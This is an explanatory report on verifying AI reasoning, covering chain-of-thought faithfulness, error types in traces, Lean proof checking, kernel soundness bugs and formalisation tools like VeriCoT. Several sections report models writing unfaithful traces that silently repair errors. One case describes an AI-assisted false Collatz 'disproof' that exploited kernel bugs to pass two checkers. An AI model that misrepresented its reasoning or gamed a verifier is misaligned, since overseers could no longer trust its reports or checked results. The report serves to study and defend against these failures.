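# Trustworthy reasoning in AI: how logical, causal and probabilistic inference can be made transparent and checked

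## What makes a reasoning process transparent, traceable or verifiable?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It answers a question by producing one token after another, each depending on all the text before it. In 2022 researchers showed that models do better on hard questions if they first write out intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a user can obtain a chain of thought by showing the model a few worked examples or by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, need neither, because their developers trained them to write a chain of thought before answering.

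Writing down steps can help a model because its network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that written steps get round this limit by letting the model record partial results and build on them for as many steps as the problem needs. Training does not ensure that the steps are correct, though. In the method that DeepSeek-R1 made popular, a simple program rewards the model if its final answer matches the known one, so a wrong step on the way to a right answer carries no penalty.

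A reasoning trace is the record of steps that a system gives between question and answer. In a language model it is usually the chain of thought, but it can also be program code or a log of calls to other software. An intermediate result is a statement or value that a later step relies on. Traces can be long. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the traces of five models into elementary steps. One model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 steps per problem on a mathematics competition for school students.

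Even a short trace can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Suppose that 24 boxes hold 6 bulbs each and that a third of the bulbs are faulty. How many work? A model writes: "24 × 6 = 134, so 48 are faulty, so 96 work." The answer is right, but 24 × 6 is 144. The model cannot have derived the later numbers from 134, because a third of 134 is just under 45, and 134 less 48 is 86. Both later numbers fit 144. The network may have computed 144 and written a wrong digit, or it may have reproduced an answer from its training data; the text is not enough to tell which.

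Logical inference, which includes arithmetic, draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. If every bulb in box 7 is faulty and this bulb came from box 7, then this bulb is faulty. Causal inference concerns what would change if somebody intervened, for example whether gentler handling would mean fewer faulty bulbs. A high fault rate among roughly handled boxes is not enough to show that it would, because the rough carrier may also carry the cheapest bulbs. Probabilistic inference measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, such as how likely it is that a third of the stock is faulty when 4 bulbs in a sample of 12 fail.

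### Three properties that come apart

A reasoning process is **transparent** if it is open to inspection in a form the inspector can understand. It is **traceable** if the inspector can follow each result back to the premises, data and steps it rests on. It is **verifiable** if the inspector has a procedure for testing each step without having to trust the system that produced it.

A reasoning trace can be transparent, traceable or verifiable without being the other two. "There are 48 faulty bulbs, which leaves 96" is easy to read, but it doesn't show where the 48 comes from, and nobody can check the subtraction without the total. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls such a step incoherent, meaning that the earlier steps do not supply what it needs. The equations 24 × 6 = 144, 144 ÷ 3 = 48 and 144 − 48 = 96 can be checked with a calculator, but nothing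 links the 6 to the contents of a box, and a reader who has not seen the problem cannot tell what the equations are about. A company's audit log might be traceable because it names the internal record behind every figure, while outsiders can neither read those records nor rerun the program. A trace can also have two of the properties without the third. A computer-generated proof of several million lines, each citing the earlier lines it uses, is traceable and verifiable, but no person can take it in.

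Transparency also depends on which record the inspector gets. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four: the activity inside the network, the raw trace, the summary a provider may release in place of the trace, and the explanation in the user's interface. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may drop hesitations and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, summarizing the bulb trace as "multiplied boxes by bulbs, then subtracted the faulty third" would leave out the 134.

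Older systems were easier to trace. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, held its medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which a physician is asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, with the conditions it has already established and the one still open. Typing HOW about one of the established conditions brings up the rule used to establish it and a degree of certainty, 0.8. Typing HOW about another gets the reply "You said so", with the number of the question the physician had answered. MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, so the rules it printed were the ones it had run.

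MYCIN's record traced advice back to the program's rules but did not give the reasons for them. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. Clancey pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that this reason appeared nowhere in the program. He ran into the problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students could trace a piece of advice to its rule but could not tell whether the rule was any good.

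### Right answers, valid steps, true premises, faithful traces

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning in everyday terms as arriving at a sound conclusion by linking steps that follow from each other. This description combines several requirements. A **valid step** has a conclusion that follows from the statements it cites, whether or not they are true. **Sound reasoning** starts from true premises and has only valid steps. A **faithful trace** reflects the computation that produced the answer. Some variants of the bulb trace show how these properties combine.

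| Trace | Right answer? | All steps valid? | Premises true? | Does the text count against faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 6 = 144, so 48 are faulty, so 96 work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 24 × 6 = 134, so 48 are faulty, so 96 work | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 24 boxes of 8 make 192, half are faulty, so 96 work | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 24 × 6 = 134, so about 45 are faulty, so about 89 work | No | No | Yes | No |

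Sound reasoning guarantees a right answer, but a model can also reach a right answer through unsound reasoning. In the trace with boxes of 8, two misreadings of the problem cancel out. The trace that ends in 89 contains a slip and carries it through consistently, as one would expect if the model had worked from the numbers it wrote. This failed trace is better evidence of how the model got its answer than the trace that gets 96 from 134. The flawless trace is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had memorized the answer could write exactly the same lines.

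"True premises" here means premises that match the problem as stated. Inspecting the trace cannot establish whether a third of the bulbs in a real warehouse are faulty.

*Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how language models handle multi-step problems, classifies the errors in these traces. A local error is a wrong computation from right inputs, like the 134. A propagation error is a right computation from wrong inputs, like the 45. A restoration error is a right value from a wrong computation, like the jump from 134 to 48. In one of the study's tests, multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the working.

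Restoration errors also occur on ordinary problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. Raj has cut bananas from a tree, leaving 100 on it. He has eaten 70 and has twice as many left in his basket. How many were on the tree at first? The model used y for the number of bananas in the basket and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change, and reached the right answer, 310. Across five models from 2024, such silent repairs appeared in 0% to 2.1% of correct responses, depending on the model and the problem set. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute them to contamination, since the models had probably seen these questions and answers in training.

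*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a far higher rate, with flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers of three small models. That study counted every trace that scored below 0.8 on its own scale, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted only mistakes that were corrected in a later step without acknowledgement. The figures therefore measure different things, and neither is a general rate at which models are right for the wrong reasons.

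When a model reaches a right answer that its steps do not support, it may be able to produce the answer without them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls unsupported jumps to a correct result "Miracle Steps". When the researchers made models give only a final answer, with no working, the correct one was among the top candidates for 83% of the problems where such jumps had occurred. Lucky guessing is a poor explanation, since the answers included whole numbers up to 999 and algebraic expressions.

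A wrong step can also appear beside a right answer because the model tried an idea and dropped it. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong steps in the work of three reasoning models and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and only 6.0% contributed to a right one, as the 134 appears to do. These shares are estimates, because a language model identified the links between steps. Its links scored 0.646 against links drawn by people, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.869 in a later comparison with the researchers' own corrections of its output.

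A model may also correct itself openly. "24 × 6 = 134. No, 144" contains a wrong step but gives no reason to doubt that the trace is faithful. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted wrong numbers in correct traces and let the models continue. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and fixed it, and sometimes it used the right number without mentioning the error. Larger errors led to more recoveries in total, but silent recoveries became rarer in GPT-4 and much more common in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

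### Faithful and merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations and writes its own after the decision has been made. Its explanations may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that they have any connection with the decision. The worst case may be a judge receiving a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge will take the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

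Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, however carefully they read it. Anyone who could see whether it was faithful, meaning that it matched the model's workings, would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, but would learn nothing about how it decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies, so some mismatch is certain, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

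The bulb trace is unusual because a reader can tell from the text alone that it is unfaithful. More often, an unfaithful trace looks like the flawless one in the table, so tests of faithfulness change something, such as a step, and observe whether the answer changes too. The links a reader sees between steps may also differ from the ones the network uses. Lee and colleagues compared the links in the text with a measure of how much hiding one step changes the model's probabilities for a later one. The measure predicted the textual links barely better than a rule that joins each step to its nearest neighbours. The network may rely on different steps than the text suggests, or the measure may be too noisy for steps that are far apart, and the comparison can't be used to tell which.

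Lee and Hockenmaier note that "faithful" is also commonly used to mean consistent with the question and the earlier steps. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, uses the word in roughly this way and reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still end in the correct answer. In some of these traces, the model used memorised knowledge instead of the text, and that knowledge happened to be right. A trace could be faithful to the text at every step and still misrepresent the model's computation.

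### Checking, finding and the trusted base

Checking an argument can be much easier than finding it. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search in which the choice of each step, and the decision to stop, depend on what the solver has found so far. If a problem takes ten steps and each step has five options, there are 5¹⁰ possible chains, nearly ten million, and a solver with poor guidance may have to try a large share of them. A checker only has to test the ten steps of one chain. Similarly, someone factoring 8,633 by trying the primes in order must try 24 of them to find the factor 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

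Not every claim is easy to check. A pair of factors greater than 1 shows that a number is not prime, but showing that no such pair exists usually takes more work. A step like "the supplier is careless, so a third will fail" gives a checker nothing to calculate. Nwadike and colleagues therefore prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing arithmetic or replaying a log of software calls, wherever the subject allows them. Where it doesn't, they accept a judge's verdict against a list of criteria but treat it as weaker evidence.

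Every check, mechanical or not, depends on assumptions. When a calculator is used to reject 24 × 6 = 134, the rejection is reliable only if the calculator multiplies correctly, somebody typed in the right numbers, and 24 and 6 are the numbers in the problem. A check's **trusted base** is everything that must work correctly for its result to be reliable. Adding a second calculator does not eliminate the trusted base, because one must then trust that the two do not share a fault. Designers can keep the base small and test it thoroughly, as they do with proof checkers, which are programs that test formal proofs line by line.

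When the checker is itself a language model, the trusted base includes an entire neural network. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. One analysis blamed a memory error on input containing null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text. All three judges accepted it, but human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character, so the error could not arise. A checker that passes a wrong step or a wrong chain has made a **false acceptance**, and this was not the only one. On 59 test cases the jury gave the exact verdict 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Li and colleagues expect newer models to judge better, which would give users better grounds for trusting the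 network but would not remove the need to trust it.

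## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A proof assistant is a program designed to keep the trusted base small. It works with formal proofs, which spell out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, in a form a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory do this by hand, but there are generally too many steps. The proof assistant mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any new proof can use.

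### How Lean checks a proof

The argument about the faulty bulb from box 7 looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem bulb_is_faulty (Bulb : Type) (InBox7 Faulty : Bulb → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ b, InBox7 b → Faulty b)
    (x : Bulb) (h : InBox7 x) : Faulty x := by
  apply rule
  exact h
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `InBox7` and `Faulty` are properties a bulb may have. `rule` is the premise that every bulb in box 7 is faulty, and `h` is the premise that bulb x came from box 7. The conclusion is `Faulty x`.

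The last two lines are the proof. `apply` and `exact` are tactics, small programs that help build proofs. `apply rule` works backwards from the conclusion. To show that x is faulty, it is enough to show that x came from box 7. `exact h` supplies that fact. Together the tactics produce an expression called a proof term, in this case `rule x h`. Lean treats `rule` as a function that takes a bulb and a proof that it came from box 7, and returns a proof that the bulb is faulty.

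Lean then passes the term to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each function in a term receives the kind of input it requires. If `h` were about another bulb, y, the kernel would reject `rule x h`. The proof terms of serious theorems are enormous, but the kernel checks them the same way.

Users do not have to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks only the term they produce. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that soundness does not depend on the steps before the kernel. The search for a proof can therefore be very unreliable. If a language model guesses wrong ten thousand times before it succeeds, the wrong guesses use computing time but do not make the final proof any less certain.

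The kernel cannot check whether x came from box 7, so it can show that the reasoning is valid but not that it is sound. This gap is narrower in pure mathematics, because a finished theorem usually rests only on definitions and a few axioms.

### Certificates from logic solvers

In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) present Lean's proof terms as certificates, meaning evidence that people can test with a small checker without trusting whoever produced it. Logic solvers use the same idea. A SAT solver, for example, looks for a way to make a list of yes-or-no conditions true together. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the answer by substituting it into the list. If there is none, the solver has to supply some other evidence, since repeating its whole search would take a lot of computation.

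Modern solvers record the intermediate results they derive. The four conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true, and a certificate of this needs only two lines: "a", then "contradiction". To test the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. The first condition then requires b and the second forbids it, so a must be true. But if a is true, the third condition requires b and the fourth forbids it, which gives the contradiction. A real certificate can have millions of lines, but the checker just repeats this simple step, while the solver may be a large program with many clever shortcuts.

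### What the axioms add

Proofs in Lean can use axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Of the three standard axioms, the first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is not empty. The third lets a proof group related objects together and treat the members of a group as equal. Authors can also add their own axioms, including false ones, or write `sorry` to leave a gap in a proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`. It also lists calculations that a tactic ran as compiled code to save time, because the kernel accepts their results without checking them.

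Anyone who accepts a Lean proof also accepts Lean's logic. Mathematicians usually take ZFC, the standard axioms for sets, as their foundation. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if ZFC stays so after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove the stronger result that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in this extended ZFC.

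The closer match is needed because a consistent theory can still prove things that nobody should believe. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC is contradictory". If ZFC is consistent, then so is this theory, although its extra axiom is false. Their result rules out this kind of mismatch between Lean and extended ZFC. If someone proved in Lean that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, a mathematician who accepts extended ZFC should accept the conclusion.

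### Four questions about AI-written code

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with new results from across mathematics. Its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard used the release to explain what "checked in Lean" means. He would ask four questions of any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning Lean processes all of it without errors? Does the code prove the formal statement? Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

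Buzzard illustrates the danger of a bad statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy it. Buzzard's version looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

But ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, includes 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can still be well formed. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, since the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to some other statement, or redefine ordinary symbols so that a statement looks like Fermat's but means something else.

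Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably put a wrong group on the list and make the theorem false. But a proof is not good evidence that a statement is correct if an error could have made the statement trivial.

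Buzzard found a more basic mismatch in OpenAI's release. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

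OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is consistent with formal checking catching such errors, but three cases are not much evidence. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems the release addressed. Four days after the release, they noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal problem statements matched the originals. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still had not gone through all four tests, although he had no reason to expect failures. Even a paper that passes all four may contain a faulty prose argument, because the Lean proof need not follow the prose, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

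Large proofs are hard to compile. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved on paper. According to Hales, the project generated 13 million lines in 11 days. An earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people some 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat code, but his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

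A Lean project can build successfully without its main theorem being checked. A project consists of many files, and the build processes only those that the project's settings point it to. The Lean community therefore tells authors to make sure that the file with the main theorem is among them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is defined on complex numbers and is closely tied to the primes. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and answered each of Buzzard's four questions.

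The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In one line, it states that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a page on an AI-written website, explains why the line mentions 1. Zeta has no value there, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977. The formal statement David Loeffler first announced did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. The value is not 0, so the exclusion turns out to make no difference, but even specialists had to reconsider a one-line statement.

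Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. They then had to confirm that it proved Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and not a similar-looking one. At 17 million lines, the code was too long for anyone to rule out by reading that some file had changed the meaning of a symbol. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement without a proof and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, compared this file with the theorem in Alpöge's library. According to the Lean reference manual, comparator reports a match only if the two statements and every definition they depend on agree exactly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the copy of Mathlib used by the proof was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, and that the theorem used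 only the three standard axioms.

To test the proof itself, the community first exported it to a file containing only definitions, statements and proof terms. Compiling Lean code runs programs, because tactics are programs and authors can write their own. A malicious tactic could interfere with the kernel's memory or add a theorem that the kernel had never checked. The exported file contains nothing to execute, so separate checkers can read it without running any of the original code. The Riemann export takes up about 62 gigabytes.

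Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. One of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so it returned no verdict, which Sutherland distinguishes from a rejection. The newer version supported the definition and accepted the proof.

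*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo with the same result. Rubinstein also tested a shorter version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and all six kernels that come with Lean, including two variants of the official one, accepted it. By then nobody had finished a human-readable version of the argument.

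Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the model that had helped to find the proof. Sutherland has published the exported file and the commands, so anyone who distrusts Claude can repeat the check without it on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory. This also partly answers Benjamin Friedman, who argues in Proofs and Prompts that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Most people who accept the Riemann proof do rely on others to have run the checkers. Unlike with most authorities, though, a doubter can run the checkers on the public file or write a new checker.

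### A false proof that two kernels accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, made with the help of AI. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it, but the proof was wrong. It exploited a bug in the kernel, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

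The bug concerned how Lean defines new kinds of objects. An author can define a kind by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested definition, the new kind appears inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nested definitions by translating them into a simpler form. Some definitions have a parameter that none of the building rules mention, and the translation dropped such parameters before the kernel had checked them. An author could put a meaningless expression in one of these parameters and use it to derive a contradiction. In Lean, as in ordinary logic, a contradiction proves every statement, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

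Nanoda did check these parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof term extracted one component from a compound object, nanoda did not confirm that the term named the right kind of object. Its developers had fixed this a week before anyone reported the bug in the official kernel, but the "disproof" was checked with an older version. That version wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the official design.

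De Moura's team released a fix within an hour of the report. He stresses that the theory behind Lean was not at fault, and that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. An up-to-date second kernel would have caught it. Still, the case weakens the argument that using several checkers is safe because they are unlikely to fail together. A lazy or unlucky author would probably not have hit both bugs, but somebody searching for a proof that passes both checkers can aim for that combination.

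Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames Lean's design. He works on Isabelle, a rival proof assistant that constructs recursive definitions from more basic axioms outside the kernel, so mistakes in that construction cannot produce a contradiction. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He also doubts the value of second checkers, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence in their favour. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped to find several more mistakes in Lean's official kernel, using an AI specialised in security, and the second checker nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's remark still stood, because these mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from false proofs that someone had published.

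Some bugs lie outside the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean putting its blue check marks next to a short, nonsensical proof. The security company had found a fault in the function Lean uses to cut up text. All stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, had this fault. Nanoda is written in a different programming language, Rust, and checks the exported file without using the faulty function.

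### Kernels with proofs of their own

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that people worried AI agents would exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but he still wanted a checker that was proved never to accept a false theorem. Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, and proved it correct under his close supervision.

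The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that each accepted theorem is true when interpreted as a claim about sets. No such interpretation can make a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. This rules out contradictions caused by programming mistakes, like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", and by possible flaws in Lean's logic.

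The guarantee still depends on several assumptions, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The set theory used in the proof must be consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel must also have been right to accept the proof about con-leche. This circularity is less worrying than it seems, because exploiting the known kernel bugs took a program written to send unusual definitions directly to the kernel, which someone writing an honest proof would be unlikely to do by accident.

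The proof is about con-leche's source code, but the computer runs machine instructions that Lean's compiler produces from that code. An error in the compiler, or in Lean's routines for large numbers, could therefore still let a false proof through. So Breitner used AI to rewrite con-leche in Rust, which uses a different compiler. The Rust version, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same checking method. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug. If both checkers accept a proof, an error in either compiler is much less of a concern.

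The Lean reference manual lists further assumptions for checking a suspicious proof with comparator. The sandbox that contains the untrusted code during compilation must be secure, comparator must work properly, and the statement must express what its writers meant. Verified kernels cannot check the last assumption, so Con-leche would accept a valid proof of a badly worded conjecture.

Size is a practical limit too. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, about three times as many as the original Riemann proof, and some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far. His team is working on a more compact export format and on checkers that can process a proof in stages.

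## Can reasoning in ordinary language be translated into logic and checked?

**Formalisation** is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Experts had to vet only one line to confirm that the formal Riemann hypothesis matched the informal one. Translations of ordinary arguments are harder to vet, because the words have no agreed formal definitions and some premises are usually unstated. Language models can now formalise a reasoning trace step by step, but anyone who relies on the result must trust the translation as well as the checker.

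### One argument, from sentences to a verdict

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, work through an argument about benefits. A document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Does he qualify in 2023? A model answers in four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
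3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies in 2023.

The system, VeriCoT, takes the steps in order. A language model translates each step into a formula, and a logic solver checks whether it follows from what is already established or contradicts it. If it does neither, the model looks for supporting premises in the question, the document or common sense, and translates those too. Step 1 repeats the question. Step 2 needs step 1 and the unstated premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Step 3 follows from the rule in the document, which is more generous. Step 4 needs all the earlier steps.

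Step 2 translates to the formula `age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18`, and the unstated premise to `∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)`. The formulas must use the same name for the same thing. If one used `birthYear` and another `yearOfBirth`, the solver would treat them as unrelated, and step 2 would no longer follow. VeriCoT therefore shows the model the names already in use and lets it add new ones only when those are not enough.

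The solver is Z3, which can also handle arithmetic. To test step 2 with the added premise, Z3 checks whether the premises could be true and the step false, which would make Charlie older than 18. This is impossible because the premises limit his age to 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the step follows. Z3 also checks whether the premises and the step could be true together. If they could not, the premises contradict the step. If the step could be either true or false, the premises do not support it.

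These verdicts depend on the exact wording of the premises. Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the solver would have found a contradiction. With the formulas they give, it would only have found the step unsupported. A human reader assumes both an upper and a lower limit on Charlie's age without noticing, but the unstated premise sets only the upper limit, and a ten-year-old is within it. To get a contradiction, the premises must also include the lower limit, which is the current year minus the birth year minus one. Together, the two limits make Charlie 17 or 18.

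### Four systems compared

Other systems adapt this procedure to different purposes. *Safe* applies it to mathematical traces, with Lean in place of Z3 (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). *NSF-CoT* adds an estimate of which facts the model relied on (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026). PRoSFI uses the checks to train a model (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*).

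| System | What it translates | What does the checking | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Each mathematical step, as a small Lean theorem | An AI prover looks for a proof, and Lean checks it | The prover proved 81.2% of 30,809 theorems |
| VeriCoT | Each step and the premises it needs | Z3, with a language model judging the premises | 15.2% to 45.2% of traces pass, depending on the subject |
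| NSF-CoT | Each step and the facts in a supplied text | A logic solver and a language model | It outperforms three other kinds of faithfulness test |
| PRoSFI | The conclusion of each step, which the model writes in formal language itself | An automated prover | Right answers with valid reasoning rise from 22.0% to 76.1% |

Safe turns a step into a theorem by treating what came before as the premise and the step's result as the conclusion. If a trace rearranges an inequality, for example, the prover must derive the new inequality from the old one. The prover gets up to 16 attempts. A failure does not show the step is wrong, because the translation may be faulty or the prover too weak. Liu and colleagues therefore feed the whole sequence of verdicts to a small neural network, which scores the trace.

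They used the scores to choose the best of five answers to high-school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 got 49.1% of the problems right with a single answer and 55.1% using the formal score to choose. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, reached 58.1%, and the two scores together reached 60.0%. At least one of the five answers was right for 70.8% of the problems, so the combined score missed an available right answer on 10.8% of all problems.

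VeriCoT rejects most traces that reach the right answer. On questions about tax law, 80.0% of the answers were right, but only 13.2% were both right and backed by a trace that passed. The most common fault was an unsupported step. When Feng and colleagues stopped the system from supplying unstated premises, pass rates fell to between 0.6% and 3.3%, which shows how many premises ordinary reasoning leaves out. But supplying them is risky, because the model looks for premises that would make the step follow, and those may be false. A second language model accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises.

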